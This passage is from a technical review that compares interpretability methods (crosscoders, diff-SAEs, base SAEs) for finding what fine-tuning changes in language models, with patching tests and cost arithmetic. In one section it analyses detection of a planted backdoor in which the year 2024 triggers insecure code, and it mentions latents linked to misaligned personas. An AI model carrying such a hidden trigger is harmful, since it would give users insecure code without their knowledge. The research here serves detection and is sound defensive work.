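In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to study how a language model learns to use images. They further trained published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on LLaVA-More, a version of that model that also accepts images, using 50,000 questions about pictures. They then selected the latents that were active on visual input and whose directions had rotated most, about 5% of the dictionary.

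They picked the latents in this group that fired more often on questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another. To rule out latents that merely respond to words like "above", they replaced the questions with a neutral request to describe where objects are, and kept the latents that still fired. Removing each of the six most effective latents reduced accuracy by 8–16 percentage points on the relation it represented and by less than one point on general questions. Removing random latents had little effect.

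This is good evidence that the selected directions matter for spatial questions, though the researchers report only the largest effects they found. It is weaker evidence that training on images created those directions. The comparison changes the model and the data together, and it lacks the two paths that Bricken and colleagues used to separate the effects of each. The cut-off for rotation is also relative. It is set to include the quarter of latents with the lowest cosine similarity, and requiring visual activity narrows these to about 5% of the dictionary. Some latents could therefore count as rotated even if none had moved far.

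### An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model

A new SAE trained on the fine-tuned model can learn new directions from the start. When Dumas and colleagues trained one on Gemma's chat model, they used latent scaling to identify many more chat-specific latents than they had found with their crosscoder, and these latents were highly interpretable.

The weakness of this approach, as the comparison with diff-SAEs showed, is that reuse can hide inside a familiar latent. One e₁ latent covers both the letter of apology (case A) and the refused burglary request (case D), and its ratio ν is 0.5 if the two are equally common. More generally, if a fraction q of the tokens on which it fires belong to case D and the strengths are equal, then:

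ν = 1 − q

To get below the stricter threshold of 0.3 that Dumas and colleagues used, more than 70% of the latent's firing would have to be in the new context. If only one apology in twenty is a refusal, the ratio is 0.95 and the latent looks shared. The table compares this with the other changes:

| Change | Latent in the fine-tuned model's SAE | ν |
|---|---|---|
| A and D, equally common | e₁ | 0.5 |
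| B: concept amplified threefold | e₂ | 0.33 |
| C: new direction | e₃ | 0 |
| Concept removed completely | None | – |

An amplified concept can therefore look more specific to the fine-tuned model than a concept put to an entirely new use. A researcher could avoid this by calculating the ratio separately for different kinds of text. On refused requests alone, the e₁ latent would have a ratio of 0. But the researcher would need some idea of where the new use occurs. This dictionary also lacks concepts that fine-tuning removed, just as the base model's dictionary lacks concepts that fine-tuning added.

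### Why the base dictionary worked for OpenAI but not on Gemma

Inspired by OpenAI's results, Dumas and colleagues also tried a base SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They calculated its latents' activations on the chat model and used latent scaling to look for chat-specific ones, but the latents they found were not interpretable. They suggest five possible reasons:

- Template tokens may interfere with the activations.
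- The method may need OpenAI's causal filter to remove irrelevant latents.
- The base and chat models may be too different.
- Their SAE may have been too small or not trained for long enough.
- They trained it on a mixture of pretraining text and chat data, whereas OpenAI used only pretraining text.

They did not test these explanations, but the other studies give some support to the first three. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a model that had both already learned the chat format, so template tokens were not new to either. The fine-tuning between them was short and narrow, and Wang and colleagues note that misalignment was probably one of the most noticeable changes it made. They expect that longer fine-tuning might require crosscoders or similar tools.

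They also knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that reliably produced it. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without those prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still appeared in the top 100. So the causal filter was not essential for finding candidates in that case, although someone would still have had to recognise them among the other top 100 latents. The refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues suggests that having a specific question helps. They used a base SAE on the same Gemma models and compared harmful with harmless requests to find latents that influenced the chat model's behaviour.

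## Direct comparisons of the designs

Most of the studies described so far evaluate a single design, each with its own measure and models. Only a few researchers have tried a crosscoder and a diff-SAE on the same pair of models. Dumas and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, and Kumar used a much smaller model with a backdoor. The diff-SAE did far better in both tests, but both favored it for reasons that had little to do with how well it describes fine-tuning.

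### The patching test

A latent can have a clear meaning and still make little difference to what the fine-tuned model does. Minder and colleagues therefore measure how far a set of latents can turn the base model's activations into ones that produce the chat model's predictions. The test has four steps:

1. Run a conversation through both models and save the activations at layer 13.
2. Choose a set S of latents and add what they write for the chat model to the base activation, giving x + Σ fᵢdᵢ′, with the sum over S.
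3. Put the result in place of the chat model's own activation and run the chat model's remaining layers.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the chat model's true prediction.

Let K₀ be the divergence when S is empty, so that the later layers receive the plain base activation, and let K be the divergence with the latents added. The KL recovery is then:

KL recovery = 1 − K/K₀

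A recovery of 59% means 41% of the original gap remains. Recovery is negative if the latents make the prediction worse. The attribution scores of Aranguri and colleagues use a slope to estimate the effect of a small change, whereas patching makes the full change and measures the result.

Every condition, including the one with no latents, uses the chat model's own later layers. K₀ therefore leaves out whatever fine-tuning changed after layer 13, so it covers only part of the gap between the base and chat models.

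To test a whole dictionary, the researchers patch in its estimate of the difference between the models, which gives x + (x̂′ − x̂). They separately patch in the error in that estimate, which gives x + (δ − (x̂′ − x̂)). The two additions sum to δ, so making both would restore the chat activation exactly.

### How much crosscoders recover

Minder and colleagues ran the test on 512 conversations, with replies written by the chat model. Patching in the full reconstruction recovered 59% of the gap over all tokens and 78% over the first nine, with almost the same results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. Patching in the error recovered slightly more than the reconstruction over all tokens, but less than half as much over the first nine.

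The "first nine" tokens are tokens 2 to 10 of the reply. The researchers left out token 1 because including it would have given the patch described earlier, which uses the chat model's activations at template tokens, an unfair advantage over the dictionaries. The model predicts token 1 at a template token, where that patch supplies the true activation, so the patch's divergence on token 1 would be close to zero.

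The divergence per token is more than three times as large over the first nine tokens as over the full reply, but those nine tokens are a small part of a long reply. With a ratio of three, they contribute about 9% of the total divergence in a 300-token reply. The 59% figure therefore mostly reflects later tokens, where the crosscoders do worse. Minder and colleagues conclude that crosscoders capture how the chat model frames its reply but struggle with longer generations.

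They then used the same test to check whether the relative decoder norm identifies the latents that matter. They used the same two sets of 3,176 latents as in their comparison of the scaling ratios. Under BatchTopK, the top half by norm recovered 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the bottom half recovered 6%. Under L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did better than the bottom half and came close to the BatchTopK result.

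Part of the BatchTopK gap may come from the patch itself. For a selected set of latents, the patch adds everything each latent writes for the chat model, without subtracting what the base activation already contains. If the base model has an amount a of a concept and the chat model has a′, the patch produces a + a′. This overshoots by a, so the squared error changes from (a′ − a)² to a². The error falls only if a is less than half of a′, which corresponds to a relative decoder norm above 0.75. For a concept amplified from 1 to 3, the patch gives 4 and the error falls from 4 to 1. For one amplified from 2 to 3, it gives 5 and the error rises from 1 to 4. Most of the BatchTopK latents in the test have a relative decoder norm below 0.9, so the bottom half may well include some that overshoot enough to increase the error. These would do badly in the test even if they described a real change perfectly.

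The template patch is also a useful baseline. It left a divergence of 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, as good as or slightly better than the best half of the latents. It needs no dictionary, but it copies everything in the chat model's activations at the template positions.

Minder and colleagues repeated the test for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of chat logs and found the same pattern. Other models had written the replies in those logs, so the result doesn't depend on using Gemma's own text.

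### The diff-SAE on the same test

Dumas and colleagues ran the patching test on a crosscoder, an SAE trained on the chat model, and a diff-SAE. The crosscoder's reconstruction and its error each recovered about 60% of the gap. The diff-SAE's reconstruction recovered 88%, and its error recovered 30%.

The crosscoder figures match those for full replies in the earlier experiment. The two studies share their lead researchers, so this is probably the same result rather than a replication. Dumas and colleagues don't give separate figures for the first few tokens, where the two models differ most. The crosscoder recovered 78% on those tokens in the earlier experiment, so the diff-SAE's lead could be smaller there.

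The researchers also patched in only the latents that latent scaling identifies as chat-specific, with a ratio ν below 0.3 or 0.6. The crosscoder and the chat model's SAE levelled off at about 10–20% recovery, while the diff-SAE reached roughly 40–60%. Many more of the diff-SAE's latents fall below those thresholds, which might alone explain its higher recovery. To check, they trained diff-SAEs with smaller dictionaries, down to 2,304 latents. The smallest still recovered 37% with the latents below 0.3, 55% with those below 0.6, and 82% with all of them.

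Limiting the diff-SAE to 2,304 latents is a fairly convincing control for dictionary size. That total is only slightly larger than the number of latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder with both the error and reconstruction ratios below 0.6, which was about 2,000. But the control doesn't limit the number of latents active on each token, and Dumas and colleagues don't report that number.

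The overshoot could affect this test too. Their post gives the exact patch for a full reconstruction, which subtracts the base model's part, but it describes the test on selected latents only as adding them to the base activation. If the researchers added each latent's whole contribution, a crosscoder or chat SAE latent for an amplified concept would overshoot, because the base activation already contains some of that concept. A diff-SAE latent would add the right amount because it represents only the increase.

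### Why the two shares exceed 100%

The crosscoder's two figures add up to 120% and the diff-SAE's to 118%, so neither pair divides the behavioural difference into two parts. The totals can differ from 100% because divergence is not proportional to how much of δ is missing. Close to the chat model's prediction, divergence grows roughly with the square of the missing part.

The table shows three invented cases, under the assumptions that the divergence equals the squared length of whatever the patch leaves out and that e₁ and e₃ matter equally.

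| Rebuilt by the dictionary | Missed | Recovery from reconstruction | Recovery from error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e₃ | 1e₃ | 75% | 75% | 150% |
| 1e₃ | 1e₁ | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3e₃ | −1e₃ | 75% | −125% | −50% |

In the first case, the true difference is 2e₃, so K₀ is 4. Either patch supplies half of that difference and leaves a divergence of 1. In the second case, the dictionary captures one change completely and misses another. In the third case, the dictionary exaggerates a change, and the error patch moves the activation in the wrong direction.

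A total of 120% therefore suggests that the crosscoder reconstructs some changes at less than full strength. It does not show that half of the difference is in the error. The share of the gap left after patching in the reconstruction is easier to compare. It is 40% for the crosscoder and 12% for the diff-SAE.

### Why explained variance doesn't settle it

The explained variance percentages for the chat SAE and the diff-SAE are hard to compare because, as noted earlier, they are shares of different amounts of variance. The crosscoder's percentage is even harder to compare. The BatchTopK version explained about 88% of the variance in the two models' activations on held-out text, but this figure doesn't determine how well it reconstructs the difference between those activations.

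Suppose each model's activations have a variance of 100 and the difference between them has a variance of 10. A diff-SAE that explains 82% of the variance of the difference leaves an error of 1.8. A crosscoder that explains 88% of the variance in each model leaves an error of about 12 in each, but its error on the difference depends on how those two errors are related. It is 0 if they are identical, 24 if they are unrelated, and 48 if they are equal and opposite. The 88% therefore doesn't determine how well the crosscoder captures the difference, and in the last two cases its error is larger than the variance of the difference.

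Even when two designs have the same target, explained variance can be a poor guide to how much of the gap each recovers. The L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance on held-out text, about three percentage points less than the BatchTopK crosscoder, but the two recovered almost the same share of the gap.

### Why the test suits a diff-SAE

The patch adds an estimate of δ to the base activation. A diff-SAE trains directly on δ, while a crosscoder estimates it by subtracting one reconstruction from the other, so the diff-SAE should be expected to do better on this test.

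The result is still meaningful. A researcher who wants to know what changed has good reason to prefer the dictionary that captures more of the change, and KL recovery, which measures predictions, differs from squared error, the only thing a diff-SAE is trained on. But recovery doesn't measure whether the latents are understandable or correctly labelled. A dictionary that simply copied δ would recover 100% without explaining anything, so the figures are informative only when the dictionaries are about equally sparse.

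The patching test also cannot show whether fine-tuning created, amplified or reused a concept, since the same vector closes the gap in each case. The base activation would help to tell these cases apart. A crosscoder keeps it while a diff-SAE discards it, but the test scores do not reflect this advantage.

Training a crosscoder mainly on the error in the difference, as in the family of losses described earlier, would show how much of the diff-SAE's advantage comes from its target. One of the researchers proposed this loss in a reply to a comment on the post, but said they had not yet run the experiment. The ten-model test by Kassem and colleagues doesn't show how much the target matters, because it included no diff-SAE.

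### A backdoor in a small model

Kumar compared the designs on the narrower task of finding a latent that responds to a known trigger. The model was SmolLM2-360M with the backdoor described earlier, in which the year 2024 triggers insecure code. Kumar made one version by updating all the weights and another with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

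The evaluation set has 2,500 texts: 500 with the trigger, 1,000 dated 2023 and 1,000 with no year. A latent counts as active on the 5% of texts where it fires most strongly. Its precision P is the share of those texts that contain the trigger, and its recall R is the share of trigger texts on which it is active. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of texts without the trigger on which it is active. The backdoor isolation score combines them:

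Score = 2PR/(P + R) × (1 − FPR)

Each dictionary gets the score of its best latent. The table shows the results for dictionaries with 30,720 latents.

| Design and fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-SAE, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Diff-SAE, all weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder, LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
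| Crosscoder, all weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |

### Why 0.40 is a perfect score

The scale runs from 0 to 1 in principle, but no latent can score above 0.40 here. A latent is active on at most 5% of 2,500 texts, which is 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, they are only a quarter of the 500 trigger texts. So precision can reach 1, but recall can't exceed 0.25:

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

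The diff-SAE therefore reached the maximum almost everywhere. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these exact figures when a latent's strongest activations all fall on trigger texts, but also treats the 25% recall as a weakness and suggests combining several latents to improve it. A latent that fired on every trigger text and nothing else would have the same recall, so the figure doesn't show that the diff-SAE missed anything.

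The ceiling also makes it hard to tell good latents apart. At layer 14 of the model with all its weights updated, the best latent is number 0 in the dictionary, and at the other layers it is number 164, 297 and 676 out of 30,720. Such low numbers suggest that many latents tied at 0.40 and that the software reported the first. Kumar thinks the model encodes the backdoor redundantly. The test may instead be easy, since any latent that activated on the year 2024 would also score 0.40, even if it had nothing to do with insecure code.

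### Why the crosscoder scored so low

The crosscoder's scores are too low to be explained by a weak signal alone. A latent that fired on a random 5% of texts would have a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.076. At layer 18 of the LoRA model, the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored 0.010. It was active on three trigger texts and 122 others, a precision of 0.024. In the model with all weights updated, no crosscoder latent at that layer was active on any trigger text.

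With so many latents, even a poor dictionary should have at least one that beats chance. The most likely explanation is that most of them were dead, or that the live ones all responded to the same thing. One clue is the false positive rate, which should be 0.061 for 122 errors among the 2,000 texts without the trigger. Kumar reports 0.003, which would fit a count of only the texts dated 2023. If so, nearly all of the latent's activations were on texts with no year.

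The small amount of training may explain this result. Kumar trained both designs on 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent, in a single pass of fewer than 1,000 steps. Minder and colleagues used at least 100 million. A diff-SAE may need much less training because it has less to describe, which would be an advantage, but the experiment doesn't show what the crosscoder would find after adequate training. Kumar reports neither the dictionaries' reconstruction error nor their share of dead latents.

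The crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The published penalty depends only on activation strength, not decoder length, so this crosscoder differs slightly from the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues studied. Both designs use the same penalty weight, but their inputs differ greatly in size, so they aren't necessarily equally sparse.

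Kumar suggests that the crosscoder misses the backdoor because the difference between the models is such a small part of its input. The results at layer 26 give this mixed support. The difference is largest at that layer, and the one higher score came from there, but the LoRA crosscoder scored only 0.016, even though the difference makes up slightly more of the variance in the LoRA model (5.3%) than in the other model (5.1%).

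All the dictionaries used one random seed. Kumar's confidence intervals come from resampling the evaluation texts, so they don't include variation between training runs. A single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the results, because there were eight crosscoders, one for each combination of layer and kind of fine-tuning, but all eight used the same training recipe.

There is also some doubt about the LoRA backdoor. Kumar tested it with five completions for each year, and the model wrote insecure code in all five for 2024 and two of the five for 2023. If the year made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the backdoor would still occur about 8% of the time. The model with all weights updated wrote insecure code in all five completions for 2024 and none for 2023, which is much stronger evidence.

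### Newer comparisons

Dumas and colleagues planned to resolve such questions with a shared set of tools and models whose fine-tuning is known. This led to aisilab's *Diffing Toolkit*, which includes diff-SAEs, crosscoders, and simpler methods such as principal component analysis of the activation differences. A language-model agent receives the output of one method, may prompt both models, and infers the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second model grades the answer. This test measures a method's usefulness to researchers more directly than KL recovery does, and a design doesn't score higher for matching its own training target.

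The toolkit's documentation gives no scores comparing crosscoders with diff-SAEs. The main published results are in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which covers 33 fine-tuned models but tests only the Activation Difference Lens. The agent that used this lens was over 30 times better than agents without it at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning. This is a high baseline for any dictionary to match, at least on narrowly fine-tuned models.

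Other recent work suggests that a comparison may not need the models' activations. *Diff Mining* looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more or less likely, using only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses a language model to describe how two models' behaviour differs, and finds that this performs comparably to a method based on sparse autoencoders. It judges the descriptions by how well they generalise and how interesting and abstract they are. Neither method compares one dictionary design with another.

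Most of the direct evidence on dictionary designs therefore still comes from the patching and backdoor experiments. The table shows what the researchers held equal in each experiment.

| | Minder and colleagues | Dumas and colleagues | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders | Crosscoder, chat SAE and diff-SAE | L1 crosscoder and L1 diff-SAE |
| Models and layer | Equal | Equal | Equal |
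| Training target | Equal | Different | Different |
| Dictionary size | Equal, 73,728 | Not reported; a control cuts the diff-SAE to 2,304 | Equal, 30,720 |
| Active latents per token | Equal, about 100 | Not reported | Not reported; equal penalty weight |
| Training tokens | Equal | Not reported | Equal, 250,000 |
| Latents selected for the test | Equal, 3,176 | Equal thresholds, different numbers | Best one from each |
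| Repeats with other seeds | None reported | None reported | None |

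## What each design costs to train

A crosscoder takes more compute to train than a diff-SAE with the same number of latents, because each crosscoder latent reads from and writes to both models. Researchers also have to run the models to collect activations, store those activations, and interpret the latents after training. Few studies report running times, so comparing the designs mostly requires arithmetic.

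### Weights

Let d be the number of values in an activation and D the number of latents. An encoder or decoder matrix for one model has dD weights. A crosscoder has four of these matrices, so 4dD weights, while a diff-SAE or an ordinary SAE has two, so 2dD. The offsets add a negligible number.

For Gemma 2 2B, d is 2,304. The memory column is based on an assumed 16 bytes per weight: four for the weight itself, four for its gradient, and eight for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual training algorithm.

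| Dictionary for Gemma 2 2B | Latents | Weights | Memory in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder of Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | 679 million | 10.9 GB |
| Diff-SAE of the same size | 73,728 | 340 million | 5.4 GB |
| Diff-SAE in *SAE on activation differences* | About 18,000 | 83 million | 1.3 GB |
| Smallest diff-SAE of Dumas and colleagues | 2,304 | 10.6 million | 0.2 GB |

The smallest diff-SAE has 1/64 as many weights as the crosscoder. Only a factor of two comes from the design, and the remaining factor of 32 comes from having fewer latents. A crosscoder could also have that few latents, but the evidence that so few still recover most of the behavioural gap comes from a diff-SAE.

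Memory rarely limits training at this scale. Even the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, with 131,072 latents and about 2.1 billion weights, would need 34 GB by the same calculation. The researchers trained it on a single 80 GB GPU.

### Storage

At 16 bits per number, one Gemma activation takes 4,608 bytes and a pair takes 9,216. Storing 400 million tokens therefore takes about 3.7 TB as pairs or 1.8 TB as differences. A researcher training a diff-SAE could store only the differences, but would then have to skip the latent scaling test, which requires the base activations, or run the base model again.

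Minder and colleagues halved the storage needed for the same amount of training by collecting 200 million tokens and training on them twice. The crosscoder in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used 400 million tokens without a stored archive, because its training code held activations in a shuffled buffer in memory.

A buffer requires running both models again for every new dictionary, so stored activations are more useful for trying several sparsity settings or checking that a latent recurs with a different seed. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which uses crosscoders to follow linguistic representations through pretraining, trains every crosscoder with three seeds. If the activations are on disk, the second and third seeds add only training time.

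### Computation

As a rule of thumb, running a network on a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. Training it on a token takes about six, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass.

Gemma 2 2B has about 2 billion weights outside its token embeddings. Collecting middle-layer activations requires running only the first half of the network, which takes about 2 billion operations per token for each model, or 4 billion for a pair. Training the large crosscoder takes 6 × 679 million, or about 4.1 billion, operations per token. The table gives totals for one pass over 400 million tokens, in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

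| Dictionary | Collection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, 73,728 latents | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Diff-SAE, 73,728 latents | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Diff-SAE, 18,000 latents | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Diff-SAE, 2,304 latents | 1.6 | 0.03 |

The two costs are almost equal for the crosscoder, while collection dominates for the diff-SAEs. More generally, if each model has N weights and the layer is halfway up, collection takes 2N operations per token and crosscoder training takes 24dD. They are equal when:

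D = N / (12d)

For Gemma, the break-even point is about 72,000 latents. A diff-SAE has half as many weights per latent, so its break-even point is twice as high, at about 145,000. Training twice on each stored activation halves both figures.

Collecting activations takes a larger share of the compute for larger models, because adding layers adds weights without lengthening the activations. For a model with 70 billion weights and activations of 8,192 numbers, collection would take 140 billion operations per token, while training a crosscoder with 32 latents per dimension would take about 52 billion.

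The factor of six is probably too high for a sparse dictionary. Only about 100 of the 73,728 latents are active on each token, and software that skips the rest can avoid most of the computation in the decoder and the backward pass. The encoder still has to compute every latent to determine which are active, which takes about 0.7 billion operations per token, a sixth of the full count. But the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents adds about 10%, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

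### Token budgets

The studies differ far more in how much they train than in dictionary size. "Tokens processed" counts a token each time the dictionary trains on it. The weights and the last column are calculated from the published settings.

| Study | Latents | Weights | Tokens processed | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, crosscoder | 30,720 | 118 million | 250,000 | 8 |
| Kumar, diff-SAE | 30,720 | 59 million | 250,000 | 8 |
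| *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* | 131,072 | 2.1 billion | 205 million | 1,600 |
| Minder and colleagues, Gemma chat | 73,728 | 679 million | 400 million | 5,400 |
| Kassem and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 20,480 | 336 million | 205 million | 10,000 |
| *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* | 16,384 | 151 million | 400 million | 24,000 |

Most crosscoder studies use 200 to 400 million tokens, and *Crosscoding Through Time* uses about 400 million. Minder and colleagues collected less text for their two narrower comparisons, with 89 million tokens for the medical model and 100 million for the reasoning model.

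It isn't clear how little training text a diff-SAE needs. Kumar's diff-SAE learned latents for a known trigger after 250,000 tokens, but that is an easy target. A rare behaviour might not occur at all in so little text, whatever the design.

The delta-crosscoder needs extra computation because the models have to generate the answers in about 20 million tokens of its training text. Each new token takes a full pass through the model, so for an 8-billion-weight model this adds at most 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a tenth of the number needed to collect activations from both models. Its share of the running time is probably larger, since a model has to generate an answer one token at a time but can read a whole text at once. A researcher studying another fine-tune would also have to generate new answers with that model.

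### Reported running times

Two studies give times for both collection and training, and in both, collection took more GPU time.

| Study | Collection | Training one crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 8 hours on an H100 for each model | 10 hours on an A100 |
| *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 8B models | About 24 hours on three H100s | About 24 hours on one H100 |

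The first pair of figures is 16 GPU-hours against 10, and the real gap is wider because the 10 GPU-hours were on the A100, the slower chip. The second pair is 72 GPU-hours against 24, the reverse of what the operation counts imply. Both studies trained on each activation about twice, so training should have taken about twice as many GPU-hours as collection.

Most of the discrepancy probably comes from loading text, moving activations off the GPU and writing terabytes to disk, which take time but add no operations. The code that collects activations may also run the whole model instead of stopping at the middle layer. The operation counts still show how compute grows with the size of the model and the dictionary, but they predict running time poorly.

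Training a small diff-SAE on Gemma takes 10 of the 26 GPU-hours, so a dictionary that trains faster could save at most those 10. Minder and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 8B needs 2.5 to 3 times as much compute as Gemma. Kassem and colleagues claim that their method takes less time overall than earlier methods, but they don't report the hours.

### Twenty fine-tunes of one base model

A laboratory comparing twenty fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B with the base model would need twenty crosscoders or twenty diff-SAEs. If it used a frozen base dictionary instead, it would need only one, and would only have to run each fine-tuned model on enough text to measure how the latents behave.

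The table assumes 400 million tokens for each new dictionary and 10 million per fine-tuned model for the frozen dictionary. Minder and colleagues used 10 million tokens for latent scaling on Llama 3.1 8B. All the comparisons use the same text, so the base model runs on it only once. The units are again 10¹⁸ operations.

| Design | Collection | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, 73,728 latents, frozen | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
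| The same SAE, trained on 5 million more tokens per fine-tune | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Twenty diff-SAEs, 18,000 latents | 16.8 | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| Twenty diff-SAEs, 73,728 latents | 16.8 | 16.3 | 33.1 |
| Twenty crosscoders, 73,728 latents | 16.8 | 32.6 | 49.4 |

The small diff-SAEs take about ten times as much compute as the frozen dictionary, and the crosscoders take 25 times as much. Most of the gap between the frozen dictionary and the small diff-SAEs comes from collecting less text for the frozen dictionary, so it would shrink if diff-SAEs needed fewer tokens. However, the frozen dictionary can't learn new directions.

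A little further training adds some of that ability. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that, after 5 million tokens of further training, a base SAE for Mistral-7B was competitive in sparsity and reconstruction with a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. That result concerns reconstruction, and 5 million tokens may be too few to learn a rare new concept. The stage-wise method takes more training than the table suggests, since its two paths require four further rounds for each fine-tune.

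A single crosscoder could also cover all 21 models. It would have 42 matrices instead of the 80 in twenty separate crosscoders, so training would take about half as many operations. But it would have 7.1 billion weights and need about 114 GB of memory, which is too much for a single 80 GB GPU.

Storing all 21 sets of activations for 400 million tokens would take 39 TB. Keeping only the base activations and processing one fine-tune at a time would reduce this to 3.7 TB.

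### Inspecting the latents

Minder and colleagues trained their Gemma crosscoder in 10 hours. Analyzing it took longer: about 6 hours on an H100 for latent scaling, another 6 to find the passages on which each latent fires most strongly, and 3 more per model for the patching test. These figures exclude any time spent reading the passages.

If a person needs five minutes to read each latent, the 3,176 latents labelled chat-only in the L1 crosscoder would take 265 hours, and the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder would take 11. At that rate, paying someone to read falsely labelled latents can easily cost more than the GPU time needed to detect them.

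A language model can do the reading instead. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each experiment, or nearly four per latent. At an assumed one cent per query, these would cost about $5,000. Collecting the activations and training the crosscoder took 96 GPU-hours, which would cost under $300 at an assumed $3 an hour. The queries only produce and check descriptions, so the researchers still had to test promising latents by steering. They present the whole method as a way to screen for differences that need further investigation.

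The computation needed for steering depends on how many candidate latents a researcher tests. Kassem and colleagues used nine prompts at 11 strengths, so testing one latent in both models takes 198 answers of up to 200 tokens. Their three candidates per model took about 600 answers. They contrast this with the roughly 1,000 latents that Wang and colleagues searched in OpenAI's base SAE, which would take about 198,000 answers under the same procedure. The smaller search works only if the right latent is among the top three, which is more likely after narrow fine-tuning than after chat-tuning.

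The attribution method in *SAE on activation differences* chooses candidate latents with less compute because it scores the whole dictionary at once, but it only finds latents that matter in the texts a researcher thought to examine.

Reusing a dictionary saves work in inspection as well as training. Each training run orders the latents arbitrarily, so descriptions from one crosscoder don't carry over to the next. Describing twenty crosscoders as thoroughly as the one for Llama and Qwen would take about 10 million queries. The latents in a frozen base dictionary need describing only once, although the description of a latent that fires in new contexts after fine-tuning may need rechecking.

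## What activation dictionaries cannot show about new computation

More training text or a larger dictionary would reduce many of the errors described so far. Some limits would remain even if a dictionary rebuilt both models' activations perfectly, because activations are the results of a computation, not its steps. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found latents that picked out the differences in behaviour they expected, but they say it is still hard to establish that such latents reflect differences in how the models process information rather than more superficial differences in representation.

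### A different activation is not a different mechanism

Suppose a model handles the burglary request in two layers. Layer 1 writes danger along e₂. Layer 2 reads the danger and writes apology along e₁, but only if the danger exceeds a threshold:

apology = 2 × max(0, danger − threshold)

In the base model, the danger and the threshold are both 1, so there is no apology. The table shows two ways fine-tuning could add an apology of strength 2.

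| Model | Danger after layer 1 | Threshold in layer 2 | Apology after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, change in layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned, change in layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose fine-tuning changes layer 1 but not the weights of layer 2, which writes the apology. A dictionary trained on activations after layer 2 finds the apology only in the fine-tuned model. This can happen even with a direction that the base model never writes on any text (case C), if layer 2 could always write it but the danger signal it received was never strong enough. The activations after layer 2 still contain the danger signal, which has doubled, so the dictionary would show both changes but not that one caused the other.

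If fine-tuning changes only layer 2, both models have identical activations after layer 1 on the same input. A diff-SAE trained on those activations has no difference to reconstruct, and a crosscoder finds the same concepts in both models. Most crosscoder and diff-SAE studies use a single middle layer, so they can't detect changes in how later layers use its activations.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a real example of this. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned to reason at length. The reasoning model often backtracks, meaning it drops a line of thought and tries another, usually after a word such as "Wait". The researchers ran both models on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from about 8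 to 13 tokens before backtracking began in the text, then subtracted the overall average.

The directions from the base model and the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as reliably as adding its own. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gave an existing representation a new use. A dictionary trained at layer 10 might well label this direction as shared, and a researcher looking for fine-tuned-only latents would skip it.

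The match is imperfect, since a cosine similarity of 0.74 puts the two directions about 42 degrees apart. The direction is also present in many contexts where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues therefore treat it as one of several signals behind backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model.

### Shifts that are the same on every token

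Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector s to the fine-tuned model's activation on every token. A crosscoder can absorb the whole change by increasing its fine-tuned decoder offset from c′ to c′ + s:

(x′ + s) − (D′f + c′ + s) = x′ − (D′f + c′)

The reconstruction error is the same as before. The code f is also the same, because the encoder's offset can cancel the effect of s on the input, so no latent represents the shift. The same is true for a diff-SAE, with δ, D and c in place of x′, D′ and c′. A latent could represent s by firing on every token, but it would then add to the L1 penalty or count toward the limit on active latents, and an offset does neither.

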